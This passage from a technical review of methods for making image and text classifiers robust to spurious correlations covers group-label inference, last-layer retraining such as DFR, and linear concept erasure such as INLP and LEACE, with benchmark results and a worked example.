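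1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. The usual technique starts from the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the values of all the pixels add up to the original score.
2. Link each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours. The strength of the link between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls with distance.
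3. Use the links to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. These come from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and they place heatmaps close together if many strong links connect them.
4. Apply an ordinary clustering algorithm to the coordinates.
5. Inspect the clusters and decide which of them reflect a spurious feature. Each image's cluster then supplies the missing half of its group label.

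In one demonstration of SpRAy, half the images of a handwritten zero were red and the rest were white. SpRAy produced two clusters, one of images the network recognised by colour and one of images it recognised by shape. A person can then label a whole cluster at once instead of every image.

Pixel heatmaps work best when the core and spurious features are in different places, as a horse and a source tag are. A colour cast and a background texture cover the same pixels, so their heatmaps can look alike. SpRAy can instead use relevance scores from a deeper layer, where different units may respond to the two features, but someone has to choose a suitable layer.

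When the study used SpRAy to supply group labels for several remedies, SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. It may miss small groups partly because of how it links examples. If k is 10 and a group has only five members, each member can link to at most four others in the group. At least six of its ten links then lead outside, so the group may not form its own cluster.

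Other methods automate the whole process. GEORGE clusters the representations of an ERM network, then runs Group DRO on the clusters. ExMap clusters heatmaps, much as SpRAy does, then retrains the last layer. Garg and colleagues list published worst-group accuracies of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA for GEORGE, and 92.5% and 84.4% for ExMap. Heatmaps may separate the groups better than representations do, but the two methods also differ in how they use the clusters.

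### The hidden need for group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to tune settings such as the learning rate, the stopping point and, for JTT, T and λ. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure's worst-group accuracy fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which favour memorisation.

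Idrissi and colleagues made the same comparison for seven methods. These are mean worst-group accuracies over the four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Tuned by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Subsampling by class | no | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Reweighting by class | no | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting by group | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
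| Subsampling by group | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

The losses range from 10.4 points for subsampling by group to 24.4 for subsampling by class. Without validation group labels, JTT did worse than ERM. Group DRO tuned by average accuracy also did worse than ERM tuned with group labels, even though Group DRO had a group label for every training example. So on these benchmarks, group labels helped more with choosing a model than with training it.

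A validation set at least takes less work to label, because it is usually much smaller than the training set. Liu and colleagues found that JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when they tuned it on a tenth of the validation set (119 images), and 76.0% with a twentieth. But this result may be hard to repeat on other datasets, because the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are balanced. Methods tuned this way are also of limited use against a correlation that nobody has noticed.

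### Recent methods and the labels they use

Some recent methods use even more group labels than JTT does. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers environments for IRM from the network's own representations. After brief ordinary training, it averages the representations of each class to get a prototype. It then computes each example's margin, which is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's. A waterbird on land should have a low margin, because its background makes it resemble the landbirds.

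The method splits the training set at the median margin and treats the two halves as environments. Training continues with the IRMv1 penalty and a second penalty on differences in loss between the halves. This split isolates small groups poorly. Waterbirds has 240 minority images, so even if all of them fell into the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it.

At the end, the method takes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each using validation data with group labels, and keeps the best. ProME reached 93.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, but its own ablations suggest that the inferred environments had little to do with this. Before the last layer was replaced, removing the invariance penalties lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0%. Afterwards, the version with the penalties scored 90.3% and the one without them 90.7%. The labelled validation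 data made a much larger difference. Fitting the last layer to group-balanced training data instead gave only 73.8%. (The next section explains why retraining the last layer can be so effective.)

Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees use no group labels, even for tuning. The first round trains a network for one to three epochs, then splits each class into an "easy" part that the network classified correctly and a "hard" part that it got wrong. With two classes, this makes four parts. The second round trains the network to predict the part as well as the class, with a separate output for each part. The procedure can then split the parts again. To classify a new image, the network finds the output with the highest score and predicts the class that output belongs to.

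On average, the network assigned 82% of the landbirds on water to the hard landbird output and 73% of the blond men to the hard blond output. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. To choose settings, Garg and colleagues grouped the validation images by the parts the network assigned them to and used the lowest accuracy among these inferred groups. During training, ranking versions of the network by this score gave much the same order as ranking them by true worst-group accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA.

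*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies minority examples by their distance from the class averages. If a waterbird's representation is closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average, the method assigns it to the minority. It then estimates what each class average would be if both groups were the same size, by weighting the two group averages equally. Next, it learns to rescale each coordinate of the representation so that examples move towards these corrected averages, which should shrink the coordinates that carry the spurious feature. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from the inferred groups.

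Their theory gives a condition for this to work. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples and is B times as large as the core feature. The distances separate the two groups if

(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1.

The spurious feature needs to be only about 5% larger than the core feature when ρ = 0.95, but more than twice as large when ρ = 0.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker correlations. On Waterbirds, the method reached 91.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 74.0% when they replaced the inferred groups with random ones.

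ShortcutProbe uses examples of different classes that receive the same prediction, such as a waterbird and a landbird that are both classified as waterbirds. It learns a small set of directions in the representation that are enough to produce this shared prediction, on the assumption that they encode a spurious feature. It then retrains the last layer to classify the examples correctly while making those directions useless for predicting the label. Zheng and colleagues choose settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels.

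The worst-group accuracies below are published figures, in per cent. Those for the established methods come from the comparison by Wang and colleagues. That comparison also includes XRM, which infers groups from the mistakes two networks make on each other's training data.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
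| JTT | tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation labels, for fitting and tuning | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| ProME | validation labels, for fitting and tuning | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| XRM with Group DRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Neural classification trees | none | 88.0 | 86.1 | – |
| Let Samples Speak | none | 91.1 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
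| ShortcutProbe | none | 90.8 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

These results come from different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little. But they suggest that methods without group labels can now perform nearly as well as Group DRO on these benchmarks.

The Waterbirds results probably overstate how well some of these methods work without group labels. Let Samples Speak and ShortcutProbe both learn their corrections from the balanced validation set. They don't use the group labels, but somebody had to know the groups to balance that set. When Zheng and colleagues used training data instead, ShortcutProbe hardly beat ERM on Waterbirds. The CelebA validation set isn't balanced, so the results there are better evidence.

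Comparisons with JTT also need care. Li and colleagues list its 86.7% on Waterbirds as obtained without validation group labels, but Liu and colleagues used such labels to get it. Zheng and colleagues give JTT 86.7% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA in a comparison meant to exclude group labels. Those numbers match the original JTT results with group-label tuning on Waterbirds and without it on CelebA, so the comparison may mix the two settings.

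### Why data alone cannot identify the groups

No method can work out from images and labels alone which feature is spurious. Suppose the label of a coloured digit agrees with the digit's shape in 80% of images and, independently, with its colour in 80%. In one application only the shape will keep its relation to the label, and in another only the colour will. The training data are the same for both, so a method that receives nothing else will produce the same classifier. If that classifier relies on one of the features, it will fail in the application where that feature loses its relation to the label.

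When the environments are known, methods such as IRM can use them to find which feature's relation to the label varies. But if the images have been pooled with no record of their environments, an algorithm can't recover this information by searching for a way to split them, because one split makes the colour's relation to the label vary while the shape's stays fixed, and another does the opposite. Learning invariant features from pooled data therefore requires a further assumption or outside information, as Wang and colleagues note.

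JTT, neural classification trees and ProME all rely on the network learning the spurious feature first. Li and colleagues point out that whether this holds depends on the task. If the task were to name the colour of a digit, the easy feature would be the core one, and a method that treats easy features as spurious would suppress it. Their own method relies on the spurious feature being strong, whether or not it is simple. To check this, they swapped the roles in CelebA so that the network predicted gender and hair colour was the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%.

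ShortcutProbe's assumption can fail too. A network may mistake a landbird for a waterbird because it is shaped like a duck, in which case the shared feature is part of the bird and not the background. SpRAy leaves the decision to a person, who has to recognise the spurious feature in the heatmaps. (A later section covers methods in which people inspect a network's internal features.)

The standard benchmarks test these assumptions leniently, because researchers chose them knowing that ordinary networks do poorly on the worst group. Garg and colleagues also tried a dataset with a mild bias. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and they kept only 5% of the eights in the training data. ERM already scored 93.9% on the worst group, so its mistakes were less useful for identifying the rare digit. The rank correlation between their label-free tuning score and true worst-group accuracy fell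 to 0.43, and the tree scored 93.7%, slightly below ERM.

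## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

Several of the methods in the previous section finish by fitting a new last layer, and in ProME this step produced most of the gain. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that this step helps because standard training usually learns the core feature, but the last layer gives it too little weight compared with the spurious one.

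The last layer is linear, so it multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a waterbird adds 1 to the "waterbird" score and a landbird subtracts 1, while a water background adds 2 and a land background subtracts 2. A waterbird on land then scores −1, and the network gets it wrong. Cutting the weight on the background to a quarter would raise that score to +0.5 and correct the mistake without changing the rest of the network.

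### Do networks learn the core feature?

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
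| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any minority examples did badly on ordinary images, but when the background was removed it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. The result was similar when the background was the label and the bird was the spurious feature. A network trained on images where the two were perfectly correlated scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. Much as in the example above, the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

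However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned features useful for recognizing birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. A new last layer fitted to the original ImageNet features, without further training of the rest of the network, reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. CelebA gives better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature. A network trained on CelebA from random weights scored 39.8% on the worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 85.0%. The same test on Waterbirds reached only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to train a good network from scratch.

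Kirichenko and colleagues also used "Dominoes" images, which stack two pictures vertically, like the images Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label, and it shows a 7 or a 9 in one version of the dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The networks started from random weights, and the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

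When the correlation was perfect, the networks scored zero on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether these networks had still learned something about the bottom half. They froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to their representations, using data in which the two halves were unrelated. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100%, it still did well on the digits and clothes but not on the vehicles.

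A further test weakens the results at 100% correlation. The researchers trained networks on the top digit alone, without the bottom half, and then fitted the same kind of classifier. It reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. At 100% correlation, the original networks did clearly better only on the digits, where they reached 99%. In the other two versions, general-purpose features learned from the top digit could account for the result. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the original networks did better in all three versions, so a few exceptions in the training data seem to be enough for a network to learn the core feature.

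As discussed in an earlier section, a probe can recover information that a network doesn't use. This isn't a problem for retraining the last layer, because the new layer only needs the information to be available.

### Deep feature reweighting

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding is deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the training set with ERM, without balancing anything.
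2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run held-out examples through the network, record the representation z of each, and rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all the held-out examples in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to these m examples by logistic regression. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and −1, this means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

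(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random subsets and average the weights.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second penalises the size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty is useful because a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 coordinates, while a balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has only about 500 images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The averaging also helped on CelebA, where one subset gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

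The only setting to tune is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set, chose λ by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set. Their results, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | ERM: worst group | DFR: worst group | ERM: average | DFR: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
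| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

This is about as good as Group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7%. But the ERM networks here had not been tuned for the worst group. Compared with the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, the gains on the first three benchmarks shrink to between 7 and 9 points. DFR also makes such tuning less important. With one choice of training settings, an ERM network scored only 24.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, and retraining the last layer still raised that to 88.0%.

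Kirichenko and colleagues also measured reliance on backgrounds directly, using the cut-and-paste images of Xiao and colleagues. They trained two last layers on the same ImageNet features, one with ordinary photographs and the other with objects on random backgrounds. Training with random backgrounds reduced the reliance but did not remove it. When the object and the background came from different classes, the model predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time with the layer trained on ordinary photographs and 11.2% with the layer trained on random backgrounds.

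### Why the examples must be new to the network

DFR needs minority examples that the network has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced subset from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy was lower on every benchmark: 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. Their explanation is that a network represents minority examples it has trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the training examples doesn't suit new examples.

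To check this, they removed the minority groups from the first stage of training and used them only to fit the last layer. On CelebA, a network trained without blond men scored 21.7% on the worst group, and refitting its last layer with them raised the score to 89.0%. That is 8 points higher than when the first stage had also included those men. Results also improved on MultiNLI and CivilComments, and stayed about the same on Waterbirds.

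Because DFR needs new examples, its comparison with other methods is less even than it looks. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Group DRO uses those images only for tuning, whereas DFR fits its last layer to them. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet network on the balanced validation data, without the Waterbirds training set, gave 89.3% accuracy on the worst group.

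LaBonte and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that supplied the benchmark counts in the first section, tested how many minority examples the last layer needs. They started from balanced held-out sets and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, for instance, the full set had 92 images per group, and a quarter of the worst group meant 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group examples was enough for 67% of the total gain over ERM. (A later section looks at results with as few as eight.)

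### Doing without group labels

Because the classes stayed balanced throughout that experiment, part of the gain may have come from class balance alone. LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried fitting the last layer to held-out data balanced only by class. These are their worst-group accuracies, in per cent, with CivilComments in its four-group version:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
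|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced by class | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New last layer, balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| New last layer, balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing nearly matched DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA or MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues also found that they did not need a separate held-out set. When they trained on 95% of the training data and fitted the last layer to the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times, worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" and could not explain it, because the groups were equally unbalanced in both parts.

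Two of them later co-wrote *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which found a more ordinary explanation in the group balance of the data. They varied the size of the minority groups in each stage separately, from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A new last layer clearly beat ERM only if its data were better balanced by group than the data ERM had used, and it did worse if they were worse balanced. They had first suspected that ERM squeezes the representations of each class together around an average dominated by the majority group, but they found no sign of this within the usual training time.

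The earlier gains had two sources. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline sampled the smaller class more often, which can lower worst-group accuracy over a long training run (see the section on rebalancing), and fitting a new last layer recovered the lost accuracy. Hill and colleagues found that it could bring a network trained with a poor form of class balancing up to the level of one trained with the best form. This is useful when retraining the whole network would take too much compute, but it doesn't overcome group imbalance. A few combinations still beat every version of ERM by more than a standard deviation, so the choice of individual examples may also matter.

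Other variants try to improve the group balance without labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) proposes fitting the last layer to held-out training data and giving more weight to examples the ERM network gets wrong. If p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, an example's weight is proportional to

e^(−γp) / (number of held-out examples in its class).

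With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. With γ = 0, only the class balancing is left. Like Just Train Twice, this method assumes that the examples the model gets wrong are mostly from minority groups, but here the second round of training takes less than a minute.

LaBonte and colleagues' own variant, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), uses disagreement instead of mistakes to choose held-out examples. It compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved early in training and picks the examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. Only these examples need class labels, and SELF finetunes the existing last layer on them. With labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI.

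Selecting examples by disagreement has the advantage that it doesn't matter which of the two networks relies more on the spurious feature. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on, so selecting the early network's mistakes gave only 65.8%. Random selection gave 80.5% there and 80.2% on CelebA, though the CelebA results varied widely between runs. Some of SELF's success may therefore come from gently adjusting the last layer on a small class-balanced set. SELF also still needs some group labels for tuning.

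### Editing the representations

A more recent method changes the examples themselves. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, keep the network frozen, as DFR does, but treat the stored representations as something to optimise:

1. Record the representations of a class-balanced sample of training images.
2. Find the validation examples in each class on which the current last layer has the highest loss.
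3. Make a trial copy of the last layer and train it for a few steps on the recorded representations.
4. Measure the trial layer's loss on the difficult validation examples. Calculate how that loss would change if each recorded representation were slightly different, and shift the representations in the direction that lowers it.
5. After several such shifts, train the real last layer on the edited representations and return to step 2.

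Yazdan Parast and colleagues fed the edited representations into an image generator to see what the edits had changed. In the generated images, waterbirds on water had become waterbirds on land, and blond women had become blond men. The method had in effect created the missing minority examples, using group labels only for tuning.

HSFM's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 92.3% and 88.3% for DFR. These differences mean little, because the DFR figures come from earlier papers. The gap was wider on MetaShift, where HSFM reached 77.2% and DFR 72.8%. The task there is to tell cats from dogs on backgrounds that never appear in training. MetaShift has only 81 validation images, and DFR has to fit its last layer to them, whereas HSFM uses them only to guide its edits. Both methods depend on the frozen network having learned the right features. Yazdan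 Parast and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation.

### When the fault lies deeper in the network

Medical images are a harder test of that assumption. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do, so the researchers had to paste patches into 60 malignant images to build a balanced held-out set.

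The new last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than 21. It is also unclear how much of the change had to do with patches. Before the retraining, the network did about as badly on malignant lesions with a pasted patch (65.0%) as on those without one. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, and balancing the classes alone could have made the network more likely to predict "malignant".

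Le and colleagues also have more direct evidence about reliance. They used heatmaps to examine individual units in the representation and found some that responded to the lesion, some to the patch and some to both. DFR gave the patch units a weight of zero but kept some of the mixed ones. A linear layer can sometimes correct for a mixed unit by subtracting another unit. For example, if one unit computes lesion plus patch and another computes patch alone, the difference is the lesion. But the mixed units that Le and colleagues show switched from the lesion to the patch whenever a patch was present, and subtraction can't restore the lesion information that those units dropped. They show only a few examples, and they warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

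If later layers discard part of the core feature, a classifier that also uses earlier layers should do better. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tested this in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* by pooling the activations of all layers, selecting the most useful ones and fitting the final classifier to those. Compared with DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. It also rose from 67.3% to 69.7% on a skin lesion dataset, though that difference is within the spread between runs. Most of the selected activations came from late layers, so this is weak evidence that those layers discard much of the core feature.

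Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a separate classifier to each layer and found larger differences, depending on the data used for fitting. With the whole Waterbirds validation set, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% from the second-to-last representation and 93.9% from the last, so the last representation still contained the information about the bird. With the original training data, where the correlation was intact, the best earlier layer reached 87.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.4% for the last layer, and 82.0% on CelebA, compared with 56.0%, although they still needed the validation set to choose the layer.

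Uselis and Oh suggest that the last representation is too specialised to the training set, possibly because the network has memorised minority examples. On CelebA, they found that new minority images lay further from training images of the same group in the last representation than in earlier ones. This fits the finding that DFR works better with examples the network hasn't trained on. In other cases, the last representation did seem to have lost information. On a coloured-digit dataset, an earlier layer of a ResNet was 16.8 points better than the last, even with plenty of data free of the correlation. With a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the gain was only about one point.

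Texture bias is a clearer case of a fault that a new last layer cannot correct. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures that an algorithm had repainted to remove the original textures, and the figure rose to 34.0%. A whole network trained on the repainted pictures reached 81.4%. The new layer had plenty of training data, so most of the original network's reliance on texture probably comes from the features it learned, not from how the last layer weights them.

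## Can the spurious feature be erased from the representation by a linear projection?

Retraining the last layer changes the weight a classifier gives to the spurious feature but leaves the feature in the representation. Concept erasure edits the representation so that no linear classifier can predict the feature from it. A linear last layer that receives only the edited representation should then be unable to use the feature. Researchers developed many of these methods for text, where the feature to be erased was often a person's gender or race.

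### Removing one direction at a time

The simplest version starts with a linear probe that predicts the attribute from the sign of w·x, where x is the representation and w the probe's weights. The edit

x′ = x − w · (w·x)/(w·w)

subtracts the part of x that lies along w. The result always satisfies w·x′ = 0, so the probe gives every input the same score. Mathematicians call the set of points where w·x = 0 the nullspace of w, and the edit is a projection onto it.

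A single projection often leaves other directions from which a new probe can predict the attribute. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto its nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project again.
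4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Refit the network's last layer to the projected representations.

A linear classifier trained on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, could at first separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

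Each round also deletes a dimension that may carry other information. The task in Bias in Bios, a dataset of 393,423 short biographies, is to predict each person's profession. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's representations of these biographies. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

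INLP's repeated projections may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a single projection that removes the direction along which the average representations of the two attribute values differ. On word embeddings, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### LEACE and the zero-covariance condition

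*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that three conditions are equivalent for a representation x and an attribute z:

- No linear classifier can predict z with a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.
- The average of x is the same for every value of z.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.

The second condition implies the first because a linear classifier's average score over examples with the same attribute value equals its score at their average representation. If the loss is convex, the average loss on those examples is at least the loss at that average score. The classifier's overall loss is therefore at least what it would be if every example were replaced by the average for its attribute value. If those averages are equal, the classifier can do no better than one that gives every example the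 same score.

Let c be the vector of covariances between each coordinate and z. A linear edit erases the attribute if it maps c to zero. Many edits do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representation least, in mean squared distance. For an attribute with two values it is

x′ = x − c · [w·(x − μ)]/(w·c), where w = Σ⁻¹c.

Here μ is the mean of the representation and Σ is the representation's covariance matrix, which must be invertible for this form. The vector w contains the weights of the least-squares probe for z. LEACE uses w to estimate how much of the attribute an example contains, but subtracts along c, the direction in which the representation changes with the attribute. INLP uses the probe's weights for both the estimate and the direction of subtraction.

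The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. It covers only the loss of linear classifiers, and it doesn't ensure that erasure preserves the core feature.

### A worked example

Suppose the label y and the attribute z are each +1 or −1, equally often, and agree in 90% of cases. The representation has two coordinates,

x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = z + noise,

where the noise terms are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The core feature is x₁ and the spurious one is x₂, so a good eraser should delete x₂ and keep x₁.

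The covariance of x₂ with z is 1. But x₁ also has a covariance with z, of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the label usually matches the attribute. Hence c = (0.8, 1), and a linear eraser fitted to all the data has to remove that direction. Only one combination of the coordinates survives:

x₁ − 0.8x₂.

Its covariance with z is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, as required. In the majority groups, where y = z, it equals 0.2y plus noise. In the minority groups it equals 1.8y plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.64 in both cases, so the sign is a poor guide to the label in the majority and an excellent one in the minority:

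| Score used to predict y | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit to both coordinates, x₁ + 0.33x₂ | 99.4% | 90% |
| Core feature alone, x₁ | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| After erasure fitted to all the data, x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 62% | 99.8% |

Erasure has reversed the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature, so in Waterbirds terms, a water background would now count as evidence against a waterbird. Worst-group accuracy falls from 90% to 62%, and the majority becomes the worst group.

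If the eraser is instead fitted within each class, it deletes x₂ and leaves x₁ intact. Among examples with the same label, x₁ varies only through noise, which does not covary with z, so the direction to remove is (0, 1). Fitting the eraser to group-balanced data would do the same, because the label and the attribute would then be uncorrelated.

### How removal damages the core feature

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that INLP can fail in this way. When the attribute and the label are correlated, the probe for the attribute also uses the core feature. In the example, the least-squares probe for z gives x₁ a third as much weight as x₂.

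Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe maximising the margin between the two attribute values can give weight to the core feature, even when the attribute's own features allow 100% accuracy. The examples closest to the boundary determine the margin. If the core feature helps to separate those few examples, giving it some weight widens the margin.

INLP then mixes the two features before removing both. In the worked example, the first projection leaves only x₁ − 0.33x₂. A classifier that previously used x₁ alone would now depend on the spurious feature too. The sign of the remaining coordinate still predicts z with 81% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes that coordinate and leaves nothing.

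To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples with only one value of the attribute, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then froze these classifiers and applied INLP to the representations. A successful removal method should have had almost no effect. On a two-class version of MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, accuracy fell to chance at every strength of correlation they tried. On two Twitter datasets, where the attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. When the label and attribute were uncorrelated, accuracy did not fall this far.

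Stopping INLP early to preserve accuracy doesn't reliably reduce the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. In one artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the spurious attribute was sentence length, which matched the label in 80% of examples. Accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing the sentence length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

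These results also cast doubt on the test of reliance from the first section, in which researchers remove an attribute from the representation and check whether the network's behaviour changes. Here accuracy collapsed even though the classifiers had not been using the attribute.

Kumar and colleagues' main experiments test INLP under harsher conditions than it was intended for, because the last layer stays frozen. Ravfogel and colleagues refit that layer, and in their classification experiments they also trained each probe within one randomly chosen class. Even so, accuracy fell sharply when the correlation was strong. In one experiment, they predicted whether tweets were happy or sad after removing information about race, as inferred from dialect. With no correlation between race and sentiment, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones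 were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some loss was expected because race helped predict the label. But a classifier that ignored race should still have reached about 75%, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment as well.

Adversarial removal, which trains a network to prevent a probe from predicting the spurious feature, has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues found that it reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, and made no significant difference on their other three datasets.

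### Preserving the covariance with the label

One reply is to protect the core feature explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection now known as SPLINCE. If P is the matrix of the projection, it must satisfy

P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

SPLINCE is a linear projection that erases the attribute, as LEACE does, and keeps the covariance between the representation and the label. Among the projections that do both, it changes the representation least.

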